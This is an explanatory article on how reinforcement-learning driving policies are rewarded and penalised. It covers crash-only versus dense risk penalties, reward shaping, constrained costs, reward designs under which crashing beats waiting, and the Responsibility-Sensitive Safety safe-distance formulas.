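# Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules as risk penalties in reinforcement learning for autonomous driving

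## How a driving policy learns from rewards and costs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It receives a score after each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Researchers in autonomous driving use this method to train software that decides when to change lanes, plans a path, or sets steering and braking directly. Because the program learns only from the scores, how cautiously it drives depends on how danger affects them. Many designs penalise danger only when a crash happens. Others penalise it earlier, using measures such as those from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published set of driving rules with formulas for the minimum safe distance between road users.

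A car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a straight road, 30 metres behind a truck moving at a constant 15 metres per second. Once a second, the car's software chooses how hard to accelerate or brake.

### States, policies and returns

The learning vehicle is the *agent*. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, described here by the gap and the two speeds, and an *action* is something the agent does, such as braking gently. A *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a map from each state to a probability for every action. After each action, the environment, usually a simulator, returns a new state and a single number called the *reward*. If the current state contains all the past information relevant to predicting the future, this setup is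 a *Markov decision process*. Real traffic rarely meets this condition fully, because the agent cannot see what the truck driver is about to do.

The agent does not simply chase the next reward. It tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return from time $t$ as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

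where $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward matters. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the value in all the sums below, each step of delay takes 5% off a reward's weight. The best, or *optimal*, policy is the one with the highest expected return, meaning the average over many drives.

The length of a step matters as much as the discount factor. Suppose the car will hit the truck in six seconds and the crash gives a reward of −50. With one decision a second, the crash contributes $0.95^5 \times (-50)$, or about −38.7, to the current return. With ten decisions a second and the same $\gamma$, it contributes about −2.4, which does little to encourage early braking. This example supports Knox and colleagues, who treat it as a warning sign when a paper doesn't report its discount factor or step length.

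### Sparse and dense signals

Suppose the −50 is the only safety signal. If the car holds its speed, the gap shrinks by 5 metres each second, and the agent receives five rewards of zero and then −50. It has to learn on its own that the −50 results from a choice it made several seconds earlier. A signal that is zero at nearly every step is called *sparse*, and a safety signal that stays at zero until a collision is called a *crash-only penalty*. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the crash-only penalty as the simplest way to put safety into a reward and cite a dozen driving papers that use it.

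A *dense* signal gives feedback along the way. For example, the car could also receive a reward of −1 for every second that ends without a crash but with the car less than 20 metres from the truck. The car that holds its speed would then lose a point in the third, fourth and fifth seconds. A reward term like this, which penalises dangerous situations or actions before any collision, is called a *risk term*.

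The two signals also differ when nobody crashes. If the car brakes at the last moment, matches the truck's speed and then follows it indefinitely at 5 metres, the crash-only penalty gives it a return of zero, the same as a car that settles 25 metres back. With the risk term, the return for following at 5 metres is $-0.95^2/(1-0.95)$, or about −18, while the return for staying 25 metres back is still zero.

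Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a sparse penalty for collisions with a dense penalty for risky driving. The relative sizes of the two penalties matter. If the risk penalty were −3 a second instead of −1, endless tailgating would have a return of about −54 and driving straight into the truck would have a return of about −46, assuming that a crash ends the *episode* (one drive in training) and all further penalties. The agent would then prefer crashing to tailgating.

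### Reward shaping

Adding extra rewards to guide a learner is called *reward shaping*. The agent trains on the sum $R + F$, where $R$ is the original reward and $F$ the extra one, but the designer still judges the result by $R$ alone. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a standard example of how this can fail, a simulated bicycle from 1998. Its designers rewarded the agent for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles to collect that reward repeatedly.

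Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that rules this out:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state before the action $a$, $s'$ is the state after it, and $\Phi$, the *potential*, is any function that assigns a number to each state. The formula works because every payment is temporary: *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains it as adding a potential on one transition and subtracting it on the next. Over a drive of $T$ steps the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves

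$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k F(s_k, a_k, s_{k+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent does not choose its starting state, so $-\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every policy. The other term goes to zero on an endless drive if $\Phi$ is bounded. On a drive that ends, the designer removes it by setting $\Phi$ to zero in every final state. This kind of shaping therefore shifts every policy's return by the same constant and does not change which policy is best, as a short proof in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows.

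In the example of the car and the truck, let $\Phi$ be −1 whenever the gap is below 20 metres, and 0 otherwise and after a crash. The agent loses 0.95 on the step that takes it inside 20 metres. It then gains $-0.95 + 1 = 0.05$ for each further second inside, and 1 for backing out. If it tailgates forever, the entry penalty comes to −0.857 after discounting, and the later rewards of 0.05 add up to exactly +0.857. The total is zero, the same as for a driver who never came close. A crash also cancels the penalty, because the last step gives +1, so only the original −50 remains.

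So potential-based shaping can signal danger to the agent earlier without changing the final ranking. In the simplest algorithms, which keep a table of estimated returns, shaping is equivalent to starting with better estimates. Bahrpeyma cites a 2003 proof by Wiewiora that a learner with shaping whose table starts at zero behaves like one without shaping whose table starts at $\Phi(s)$, provided that both pick actions by comparing the estimates within each state.

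Most risk terms do not have this form. No later reward cancels a plain penalty of −1 for each second spent too close. Ng and colleagues proved that any added reward without this form may change which policy is best, unless the designer can make further assumptions about the environment. Designers often intend this change, because ranking a tailgater below a driver who keeps back requires a penalty that is not cancelled later.

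Knox and colleagues are wary of reward shaping. They judged that 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed used it, in one case to encourage keeping a greater distance from other vehicles. Shaping can have unintended effects. For example, they point out that a penalty for changing lanes, used in another of the papers, also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. Worse, shaping may help an agent learn faster, and so seem successful, while lowering the best performance the agent can reach. They advise designers to specify the true reward and the shaping reward separately and report both.

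The disagreement is about why near misses matter. If coming close to a crash is bad in itself, because it frightens people or leaves no room for someone else's mistake, then it belongs in the true reward, and it is correct for the penalty to change the best policy. If near misses matter only because they predict crashes, a lasting penalty can make the agent give up useful driving without making it any safer.

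### Costs with a limit

The designer can also keep danger out of the reward altogether. A *cost* is a safety signal that the agent tracks separately and must hold below a limit. The resulting problem is a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), which Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, state as

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

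where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_C(\pi)$ its expected discounted total cost, and $d$ the limit. Give each second spent less than 20 metres from the truck a cost of 1, and set the limit at 5. The endless tailgater, with a total of about 18, breaks the limit. A car that spends three seconds too close and then drops back, with a total of about 2.6, stays within it. The designer no longer has to decide how much lost time a second of tailgating is worth, only how much tailgating is tolerable.

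The usual way to solve a CMDP is to adjust the penalty on cost during training. The algorithm trains the policy on $R - \lambda C$, the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, where $\lambda$, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is never negative. It then compares the policy's total cost with the limit. If the cost is too high, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the excess; if the cost is below the limit, it lowers $\lambda$. For example, the tailgater's cost of 18 exceeds the limit of 5 by 13. If $\lambda$ starts at 0.1 and rises by one hundredth of the excess, the penalty for each second too close increases from 0.1 to 0.23. This makes tailgating less attractive in the next round of training, and the cycle repeats until the total cost settles near the limit.

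With $\lambda$ fixed, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a risk term of weight $\lambda$, so algorithms built for unconstrained problems can solve it, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes. But the multiplier adjusts with a lag. Stooke and colleagues observed that costs overshot the limit and then oscillated around it throughout training, because the multiplier responds to the sum of past violations. They damped the oscillations by making the multiplier also respond to the current violation and its rate of change. Bista warns that a policy may break the limit while the multiplier is still adapting.

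A cost can be separate from the reward and still arrive only after a crash. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025), the cost measures undesirable outcomes such as collisions, so it can be as sparse as a crash-only penalty. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a continuous, forward-looking cost between 0 and 1, and justifies the CMDP on the ground that reward shaping alone offers no formal safety guarantee. That criticism is fair, but a CMDP limits the average cost over many drives, so a policy can stay within that limit and still drive dangerously on a few of them.

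### Time to collision and headway

The 20-metre threshold in the example is crude because 20 metres is generous in a car park but short on a motorway. Most risk terms therefore use measures that depend on speed.

*Time to collision* (TTC) is the time until two road users would touch if they kept their present motion. For one vehicle following another, *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) computes it as the bumper-to-bumper gap divided by the difference in speed. In the opening scene that is 30 / (20 − 15) = 6 seconds. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the typical penalty as zero while TTC is above a threshold, and either constant or growing as 1/TTC below it. With a threshold of 4 seconds and the 1/TTC penalty, the car's penalty would be zero at 30 metres and 0.5 at 10 metres, where its TTC is 2 seconds.

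*Headway* is the gap to the vehicle ahead. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines it both as a distance and as the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current position. The car in the scene has a headway of 30 metres, or 30 / 20 = 1.5 seconds.

TTC and headway give different results for the tailgater. With the car 5 metres behind the truck and both travelling at 15 metres per second, the gap is not closing, so TTC predicts no collision. *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026) uses the inverse of TTC and sets it to zero when vehicles are not on a collision course, so the tailgater would look safe. The danger shows in the headway, which is only a third of a second. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) explains that a driver that close may fail to react when the leader brakes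 suddenly. If the truck braked at 6 metres per second squared and the car kept its speed, they would touch after about 1.3 seconds.

Abouelazm and colleagues nonetheless prefer TTC, because a small TTC marks a situation that demands an immediate response, while a small headway may not. This is a good reason to use TTC to decide when to brake, but a weaker reason to train on TTC alone, since an agent penalized only for closing the gap can stay 5 metres behind another car without penalty. The RSS safe distance addresses tailgating directly, because it is the smallest gap from which the follower can still avoid a crash under stated worst-case assumptions.

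### Two meanings of "risk-aware"

So far, risk has meant closeness to a crash, which an observer could judge from the gap and the speeds at a single moment. In reinforcement learning papers, "risk" can also mean the spread of returns across many drives, and the label "risk-aware" applies to methods that address either kind of risk.

A cautious policy for following the truck might keep well back and lose a little time, for a return of −1 on every drive. Another policy might tailgate, with a return of 0 on 98 drives out of 100 and −50 on the two that end in a crash. Both average −1, so an agent that maximises expected return has no reason to prefer either. Risk-sensitive methods distinguish between them using other quantities. Bista's list includes the variance of the return, which is 0 for the cautious policy and 49 for the tailgating one, and *conditional value at risk*, the average return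 over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. Over the worst 2% of drives, that average is −1 for the cautious policy and −50 for the tailgating one.

A penalty on closeness also counts against the tailgater, but on all 100 drives, including the 98 that end well, and it requires no estimate of how often tailgating leads to a crash. Methods that measure spread have to learn that frequency from rare events, and Bista notes that estimation is harder for them. Penalties based on the RSS safe distance measure risk as closeness, and an agent trained on them may still maximise only its average return.

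## Why penalising only crashes can teach bad driving

An agent that maximises its average return weighs a crash by its probability as well as its penalty. A crash that carries a penalty of 50 and happens on one drive in a thousand lowers the average by 0.05. If the time saved by risky driving raises the average by more than that, a crash-only penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid driving that way.

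### How large the penalty has to be

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, asked what penalty would prevent this. In their example, the agent is learning to overtake. Its return is $-r$ if it has an accident and otherwise lies between −1 and 1, depending on whether it overtakes and how smoothly it drives. If accidents have probability $p$, they contribute $-pr$ to the expected return.

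Suppose a careful policy never crashes but abandons one overtake in ten. With a return of 1 for each completed overtake and −1 for each abandoned one, it averages 0.8. A reckless policy completes every overtake except the few that end in an accident, so it averages about $1 - pr$, where $p$ is the probability that an overtake ends in an accident and $r$ is the penalty for an accident. The reckless policy has the higher average return whenever $pr$ is below 0.2. At $p = 10^{-9}$, the value that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use as an illustration, this is true for any penalty below 200 million.

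In the least favourable case the careful policy earns −1 on every drive and the reckless one earns 1 whenever it doesn't crash. The careful policy then wins only if

$$(1-p) - pr < -1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad r > \frac{2-p}{p} \approx \frac{2}{p}$$

The penalty therefore has to be of order $1/p$, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ask for one much larger than that.

A target of $10^{-9}$ is strict. The simulated merging manoeuvre covers about 400 metres, so the target allows one accident per 400 million kilometres. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres for human drivers in the United States, or one per two million such manoeuvres. The target is closer to the rate of deaths, which *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) puts at one per 100 million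 miles (160 million kilometres). But even matching the ordinary human crash rate would require a penalty in the millions.

### Why a large penalty makes learning noisy

Let $R$ be the return of a whole drive. Accidents alone contribute $pr^2$ to the average of $R^2$, and the average of $R$ can't be further from zero than $pr + (1-p)$. The variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average, so

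$$\operatorname{Var}[R] \ge pr^2 - (pr + 1 - p)^2 = p(1-p)r^2 - 2p(1-p)r - (1-p)^2$$

For small $p$ and $r \ge 1/p$, the first term dominates, so the variance is roughly $pr^2$. With $p = 10^{-9}$ and $r = 10^9$, accidents lower the expected return by 1, but the variance is about $10^9$ and the standard deviation about 31,600. Estimating the average return with a standard error of 0.1 would take $10^9 / 0.1^2 = 10^{11}$ drives. If the designer raises $r$ to $10^{10}$ for extra safety, the variance increases a hundredfold.

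This matters most for *policy gradient* algorithms, which improve a policy in small steps and estimate the direction of each step from a sample of drives. The estimate from one drive is

$$\hat{g} = R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy and $T$ for the number of steps. The sum points in the direction that makes the actions of that drive more likely, and the return $R$ sets how far to move and whether to move towards those actions or away from them.

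Almost every sample contains no accident, and the gradient estimate from such a sample favours bold overtaking. When an accident occurs, that drive gets a weight of $-10^9$, while any other drive's weight is between $-1$ and $1$. That weight of $-10^9$ pushes the policy away from all of the drive's 250 or so actions, including the harmless ones. The estimate is correct on average over infinitely many samples, but a single step is nearly always misleading.

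The usual way to reduce this noise is to subtract a *baseline*, a prediction of the return that doesn't depend on the action the agent chooses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use baselines but consider them insufficient here, because the algorithm has to estimate the baseline from the same returns and the estimate inherits their variance.

They also point out that an agent has to complete $1/p$ drives on average before its first accident. A billion manoeuvres of 25 seconds each come to about 790 years of driving, which is no longer unrealistic in simulation. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained one policy on 630 years of driving in eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. But one accident is far too few to learn from, and by the variance calculation above, the agent would need about a hundred times as many drives.

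The problem is also worst for policies that are already good. An untrained agent crashes often, so $p$ is large and even a modest penalty gives it plenty to learn from. This may help explain why Cornelisse and colleagues could use a crash-only penalty to train simulated drivers that seldom collide.

Liu and Feng later named this difficulty the "curse of rarity". They proposed, among other things, training only on the rare drives that carry information about safety. These drives must include near misses, because the algorithm needs successes to compare with the crashes. They show that if a fraction $\rho$ of the data is informative, dropping the rest can cut the variance by a factor of at least $1/\rho$, which is a million for $\rho = 10^{-6}$. Their proof assumes that the squared gradient is, on average, no larger in the informative drives than in the others. That assumption fails with a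 crash penalty of $10^9$, because the crashes account for nearly all the variance.

A risk term is another way to learn from near misses. Suppose one drive in a thousand includes a near miss, and one near miss in a million ends in an accident. A penalty of 1,000 per near miss lowers the average return by 1, just as the accident penalty of $10^9$ does, but the variance is about a thousand instead of a billion. This works only if reducing near misses also reduces accidents. An agent could learn to avoid the near misses that the designer thought to penalise and still crash in other ways.

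### Hard constraints instead of a denser reward

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues split the policy in two and kept safety out of the learned part, rather than proposing a risk term. The learned part outputs what they call Desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for every other vehicle indicating whether the car should give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear of its path. A conventional planner then searches for the path over the next second that best fits these Desires, subject to hard constraints. The path may not leave the road or come close to where another vehicle is predicted to be at nearly the same time.

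If the constraints prevent accidents, every return stays between −1 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 1. The learned part handles only comfort and strategy, where an occasional mistake is tolerable. But safety now depends on the planner, particularly on how well it predicts what other drivers will do.

There is little evidence for the design. The three researchers tested it in a simulated "double merge", where cars arriving from each side have to cross to the other. They used proprietary software, did not compare the design with other methods, and called the result a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment. The argument against relying on a huge crash penalty is mathematical. The researchers published RSS the following year.

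### Published rewards under which crashing beats parking

Designers have tended to set crash penalties far too low. Knox and colleagues closely studied 10 of the 19 papers in their review, asked the papers' authors for missing details, and estimated returns for nine. For each reward, they compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They presume that anyone with a stake would prefer the parked car, but under seven of the nine rewards, the drive that ends in a crash has the higher return.

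One of the seven comes from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for complete collision damage. Another, from a 2019 paper on driving through a roundabout, subtracts 10 points for a collision but gives about 49 points a second for driving at 5 metres per second, so about a fifth of a second of driving offsets the collision penalty.

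To the two rewards that passed, Knox and colleagues applied a stricter test. They looked for the crash risk at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. If $q$ is the share of trips that succeed, the break-even point satisfies

$$G_{\text{parked}} = q\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-q)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

where $G$ is the undiscounted return of each kind of drive. One of the two rewards comes from a 2018 paper on crossing intersections with a blocked view. It gives −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across, and the break-even success rate is $(-1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835$. Driving therefore beats parking as long as no more than about one trip in six ends in a crash. The other comes from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds, and it tolerates a crash on about one trip in 26.

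| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Success | Break-even crash risk | Km per collision at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | none: crashing beats parking | – |
| Roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | none: crashing beats parking | – |
| Intersection (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 16.5% | 0.11 |
| LeTS-Drive (2019) | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 3.8% | 1.02 |

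(For the LeTS-Drive crash, Knox and colleagues print −515.71, which is the value for a collision at zero speed. Their own formula gives about −2,342, and only that figure leads to their published break-even point.)

For comparison, they estimated how often a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver crashes. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than that. Even the strictest, LeTS-Drive, would score driving above parking for a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. This implies that the teenager crashes about once every 2,000 kilometres.

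These estimates are rough because they depend on assumed speeds and route lengths and leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. But modest changes in the assumptions would not close a gap of 2,000. A fairer objection is that the crashing car also collects reward for half a trip, so the first test measures how generously a reward function rewards progress as much as how weakly it penalises crashes. One of the seven failing rewards was also built for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be held to real-world standards. The tests cover only how a reward ranks drives, so they don't show that any trained agent learned to crash on purpose.

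To repair the intersection reward, the crash penalty would have to be far larger than 10. Each successful crossing earns 1.8 points more than staying parked and covers 20 metres. Reaching 2,000 kilometres per collision would require 100,000 successful crossings per crash, so the break-even penalty would be about 180,000. Matching the human figure of 800,000 kilometres would require a penalty of about 72 million. Both penalties follow the $1/p$ rule and bring the same variance.

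Knox and colleagues address the objection that a large crash penalty can teach an agent early in training never to drive, because it doesn't yet drive well enough to justify the risk. They suggest starting from a competent policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Either could get the agent to drive, but the noise would return once the penalty was large and crashes were rare.

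### The blocked lane

A parked car can decline the trip, but a car already on the road may have no good option. Suppose a stationary obstacle blocks the lane and there is no room to pass. The reward charges $c$ for every step, to discourage dawdling, and $r$ for a crash, which ends the drive. Waiting forever then costs

$$c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \cdots = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

With $c = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total discounted penalty for waiting forever is 10. If the crash penalty is 5, driving into the obstacle is the optimal policy. The discounted penalty for waiting already exceeds 5 after 69 steps, or about seven seconds at ten decisions a second.

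The crash is attractive because it ends the drive. Sisask and colleagues draw each simulated driver's collision penalty at random, and for drivers in the upper half of the range, a collision with another vehicle also ends the drive, as it would on a real road. Their agents are rewarded for reaching waypoints and for keeping moving, so a crash that ends the drive usually means losing future reward. In the blocked lane, it only spares the agent further penalties. If the drive continues after a crash, the agent can have a different incentive to collide. Cornelisse and colleagues let it continue, giving 1 point for reaching the goal and deducting 0.75 per collision. Before discounting, an agent that collides once and still arrives scores 0.25, while one that waits until time runs out scores 0.

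*From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) uses penalties of this kind, with a penalty of $1 + v$ for a collision at $v$ metres per second and 10 for running out of time. Based on those two terms alone, and before discounting, any crash below 9 metres per second brings a smaller penalty than waiting for the time limit. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) cite the blocked lane as the reason for their RSS-based risk field, and argue that reweighting the existing terms doesn't fully solve the problem.

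### When an approach penalty helps

Suppose the designer adds a penalty $h$ for each step inside a danger zone in front of the obstacle. The agent can wait just outside the zone, or it can spend $n$ steps crossing the zone and then crash. Waiting is better when

$$h\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} > \gamma^n\left(\frac{c}{1-\gamma} - r\right)$$

The left side is the total approach penalty, and the right side is what the agent would otherwise gain by crashing. With $n = 5$ and the numbers above, $h$ has to exceed 0.97. At $h = 1$ the agent loses 10.15 in total by crashing and 10 by waiting, so waiting is slightly better.

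This result depends on the agent's speed. If the agent speeds up and crosses the zone in two steps, the total penalty for crashing is only 7.09, and crashing is optimal again. A fixed penalty per step therefore favours a faster crash, unless the zone or the penalty grows with speed. Potential-based shaping would not help, because it cancels the approach penalty by the end of the drive.

The approach penalty can also make matters worse. Suppose the car has already stopped inside the zone, a few metres behind the obstacle, where most human drivers would stop, and has no room to reverse. It receives a penalty of 1.1 per step for standing still, which adds up to 110 if it waits, compared with only about 6 if it crashes on the next step. This happens when the penalty is based on headway, because the gap stays small while the car waits. A penalty based on TTC avoids the problem because a stationary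 car behind a stationary obstacle isn't closing the gap.

### A larger crash penalty or a free wait

If the crash is certain, the designer only has to set $r$ above $c/(1-\gamma)$. A crash penalty of 11 is enough here, but at $\gamma = 0.999$ the threshold would be 100. In the blocked lane, the crash penalty of 5 fails because it is too small relative to the penalty for waiting. The penalty of 11 is just as sparse, so the example doesn't show that sparse penalties must fail.

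Raising the penalty works less well when the agent can gamble. Suppose there is a narrow gap beside the obstacle, and trying it ends in a crash with probability $p$ and otherwise costs nothing more. The agent should try whenever $pr$ is below 10. With $r = 11$, it will accept a crash risk of up to 91%. To hold it to one in a thousand the penalty has to be 10,000, and in general

$$r \ge \frac{c}{(1-\gamma)\,p}$$

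An approach penalty lowers the acceptable risk without a huge $r$, because the agent receives it on every attempt. With $h = 1$, five steps in the zone and $r = 11$, the acceptable risk drops from 91% to 44%. But the penalty is the same even when the gap is risk-free, so at $h = 2$ the agent would wait forever instead of driving through.

If waiting is the right thing to do, the reward shouldn't penalise it. With $c = 0$ while the lane is blocked, waiting carries no penalty, so any crash penalty above zero makes a deliberate crash worse than waiting. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) uses a reward of this kind. A collision gives −50, an unfinished manoeuvre gives 0, and a finished one gives more the sooner the agent completes it. A time limit can have a similar effect. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists being stuck or blocked among the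 less common reasons for ending a simulated drive. If the drive in the example ended after 50 steps with no extra penalty, the penalty for waiting would total 3.95, less than the original crash penalty of 5. This works only if the learning algorithm treats the cut-off as a real end and doesn't add an estimate of the penalties that would have followed.

Even when waiting carries no penalty, the agent can still gain by risking a crash. In the 2019 reward, finishing after 50 steps earns about 28.4 points, so trying beats never trying as long as the crash risk is below 36%. Removing the penalty for waiting also removes the pressure to resolve a standoff. Sisask and colleagues found that their policies became blocked in 17% of CARLA scenarios. In some of these, the agent had pulled out to pass a vehicle and met another coming the other way; both braked in time, and then neither moved.

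## The RSS rules and their safe-distance formulas

An approach penalty needs a starting distance. RSS replaces a fixed distance, such as the 20 metres in the car-and-truck example, with one that depends on both vehicles' speeds and how hard each might brake. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, set out the rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

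### A duty of care in formulas

The three researchers wanted to show, without relying on test mileage, that a self-driving car makes safe decisions. They estimated that human drivers in the United States have one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and they asked for a rate a thousand times lower. To confirm that rate on the road, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles and start again after every change to its planning software.

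RSS instead formalises one reading of the *duty of care*, the principle in tort law that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The hard part is deciding what is reasonable. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop its neighbours from swerving into it, so a driver who prepared for everything would never leave the car park. Human drivers get by on assumptions about how badly others might behave. RSS turns those assumptions into numbers and builds on five rules:

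1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give you, not something you take.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. Avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted the rules to match human judgement, to leave room for assertive driving, and to be simple enough for someone to prove that a car obeys them. To keep that proof simple, the formulas consider only two road users at a time. A car that faces several others calculates a limit for each and obeys the strictest.

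### Following another car

Suppose a rear car travels at speed $v_r$ behind a front car travelling at $v_f$. RSS asks how large the gap must be for the rear car to stop in time if three things go wrong together:

- The front car suddenly brakes at $a_{\text{max,brake}}$, the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect, until it stops.
- The rear car doesn't react for $\rho$ seconds, the response time, and speeds up at $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ in the meantime.
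- The rear car then brakes only at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$, the weakest braking that RSS allows it in an emergency.

A car that brakes at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v$ travels $v^2/(2a)$ before it stops, so the front car covers $v_f^2/(2a_{\text{max,brake}})$. The rear car covers $v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\rho^2$ during the response time. By then its speed is $v_r + \rho a_{\text{max,accel}}$, and it needs that speed squared, divided by $2a_{\text{min,brake}}$, to stop. The safe distance is the rear car's total minus the front car's:

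$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+$$

The brackets with the plus sign turn any negative result into zero, which happens when the front car is pulling away fast.

This calculation compares only where the two cars stop, although they could in principle touch earlier. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rule that out by showing that the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end. Once the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower from then on because it brakes harder, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

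The argument requires $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ to be no larger than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. Suppose a designer assumes that the agent can brake harder than the car ahead, and sets $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ to 8 m/s² and $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ to 4 m/s². With both cars at 30 m/s, a response time of 0.5 s and an acceleration of 3 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car gains about 2.4 metres on the front car before its stronger brakes take effect, so it would hit the front car if the initial gap were any smaller than that.

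With more usual values, let both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a_{\text{max,accel}} = 3$ m/s² and $a_{\text{max,brake}} = 8$ m/s². If the rear car brakes at no less than 4 m/s², then

$$d_{\min} = 15 + 0.375 + \frac{31.5^2}{8} - \frac{30^2}{16} = 15 + 0.375 + 124.03 - 56.25 \approx 83.2 \text{ m}$$

which is 2.8 seconds of travel. If it brakes at no less than 6 m/s², the third term falls to 82.69 and the safe distance to 41.8 metres, or 1.4 seconds.

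When both cars stand still, the formula gives a safe distance of about 0.7 metres for the weaker braking and 0.6 metres for the stronger. An agent that waits a few metres behind an obstacle is therefore at a safe distance, and a penalty based on this formula would not give it the incentive to crash deliberately that a fixed zone can create.

### Oncoming and sideways movement

Two cars that drive towards each other both have to stop within the gap between them. Suppose car 1 is in its own lane at speed $v_1$ and car 2 is on the wrong side of the road at speed $|v_2|$. Each may speed up during the response time and must then brake. A car that starts at speed $v$, speeds up at $a$ for $\rho$ seconds and then brakes at $b$ travels

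$$S(v, a, b) = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b}$$

before it stops, which is how the previous formula worked out the rear car's total. The safe distance is the sum of the two cars' stopping distances:

$$d_{\min} = S(v_1,\, a_{\text{max,accel}},\, a_{\text{min,brake,correct}}) + S(|v_2|,\, a_{\text{max,accel}},\, a_{\text{min,brake}})$$

The car in its own lane does not have to brake as hard, so $a_{\text{min,brake,correct}}$ is smaller than $a_{\text{min,brake}}$. If these are set to 4 and 6 m/s², with the other settings as before, two cars approaching each other at 20 m/s each need 117 metres between them. A car that follows another at 20 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s² needs only 24 metres.

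Sideways distance works in a similar way, but cars always wander a little within their lanes. RSS therefore adds a margin $\mu$ for small fluctuations. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the speeds at which the two cars move sideways towards each other, with a negative value for a car that is moving away. Both cars may accelerate towards each other at $a^{\text{lat}}_{\text{max,accel}}$ during the response time and must then slow their sideways movement at $a^{\text{lat}}_{\text{min,brake}}$. The same function $S$ then gives the safe distance:

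$$d_{\min} = \mu + \left[ S(u_1,\, a^{\text{lat}}_{\text{max,accel}},\, a^{\text{lat}}_{\text{min,brake}}) + S(u_2,\, a^{\text{lat}}_{\text{max,accel}},\, a^{\text{lat}}_{\text{min,brake}}) \right]_+$$

With illustrative values of $\mu = 0.1$ m, $\rho = 0.5$ s, sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s² and sideways braking of 0.8 m/s², two cars that hold their lanes need a sideways gap of 16 cm. If one drifts towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need 63 cm.

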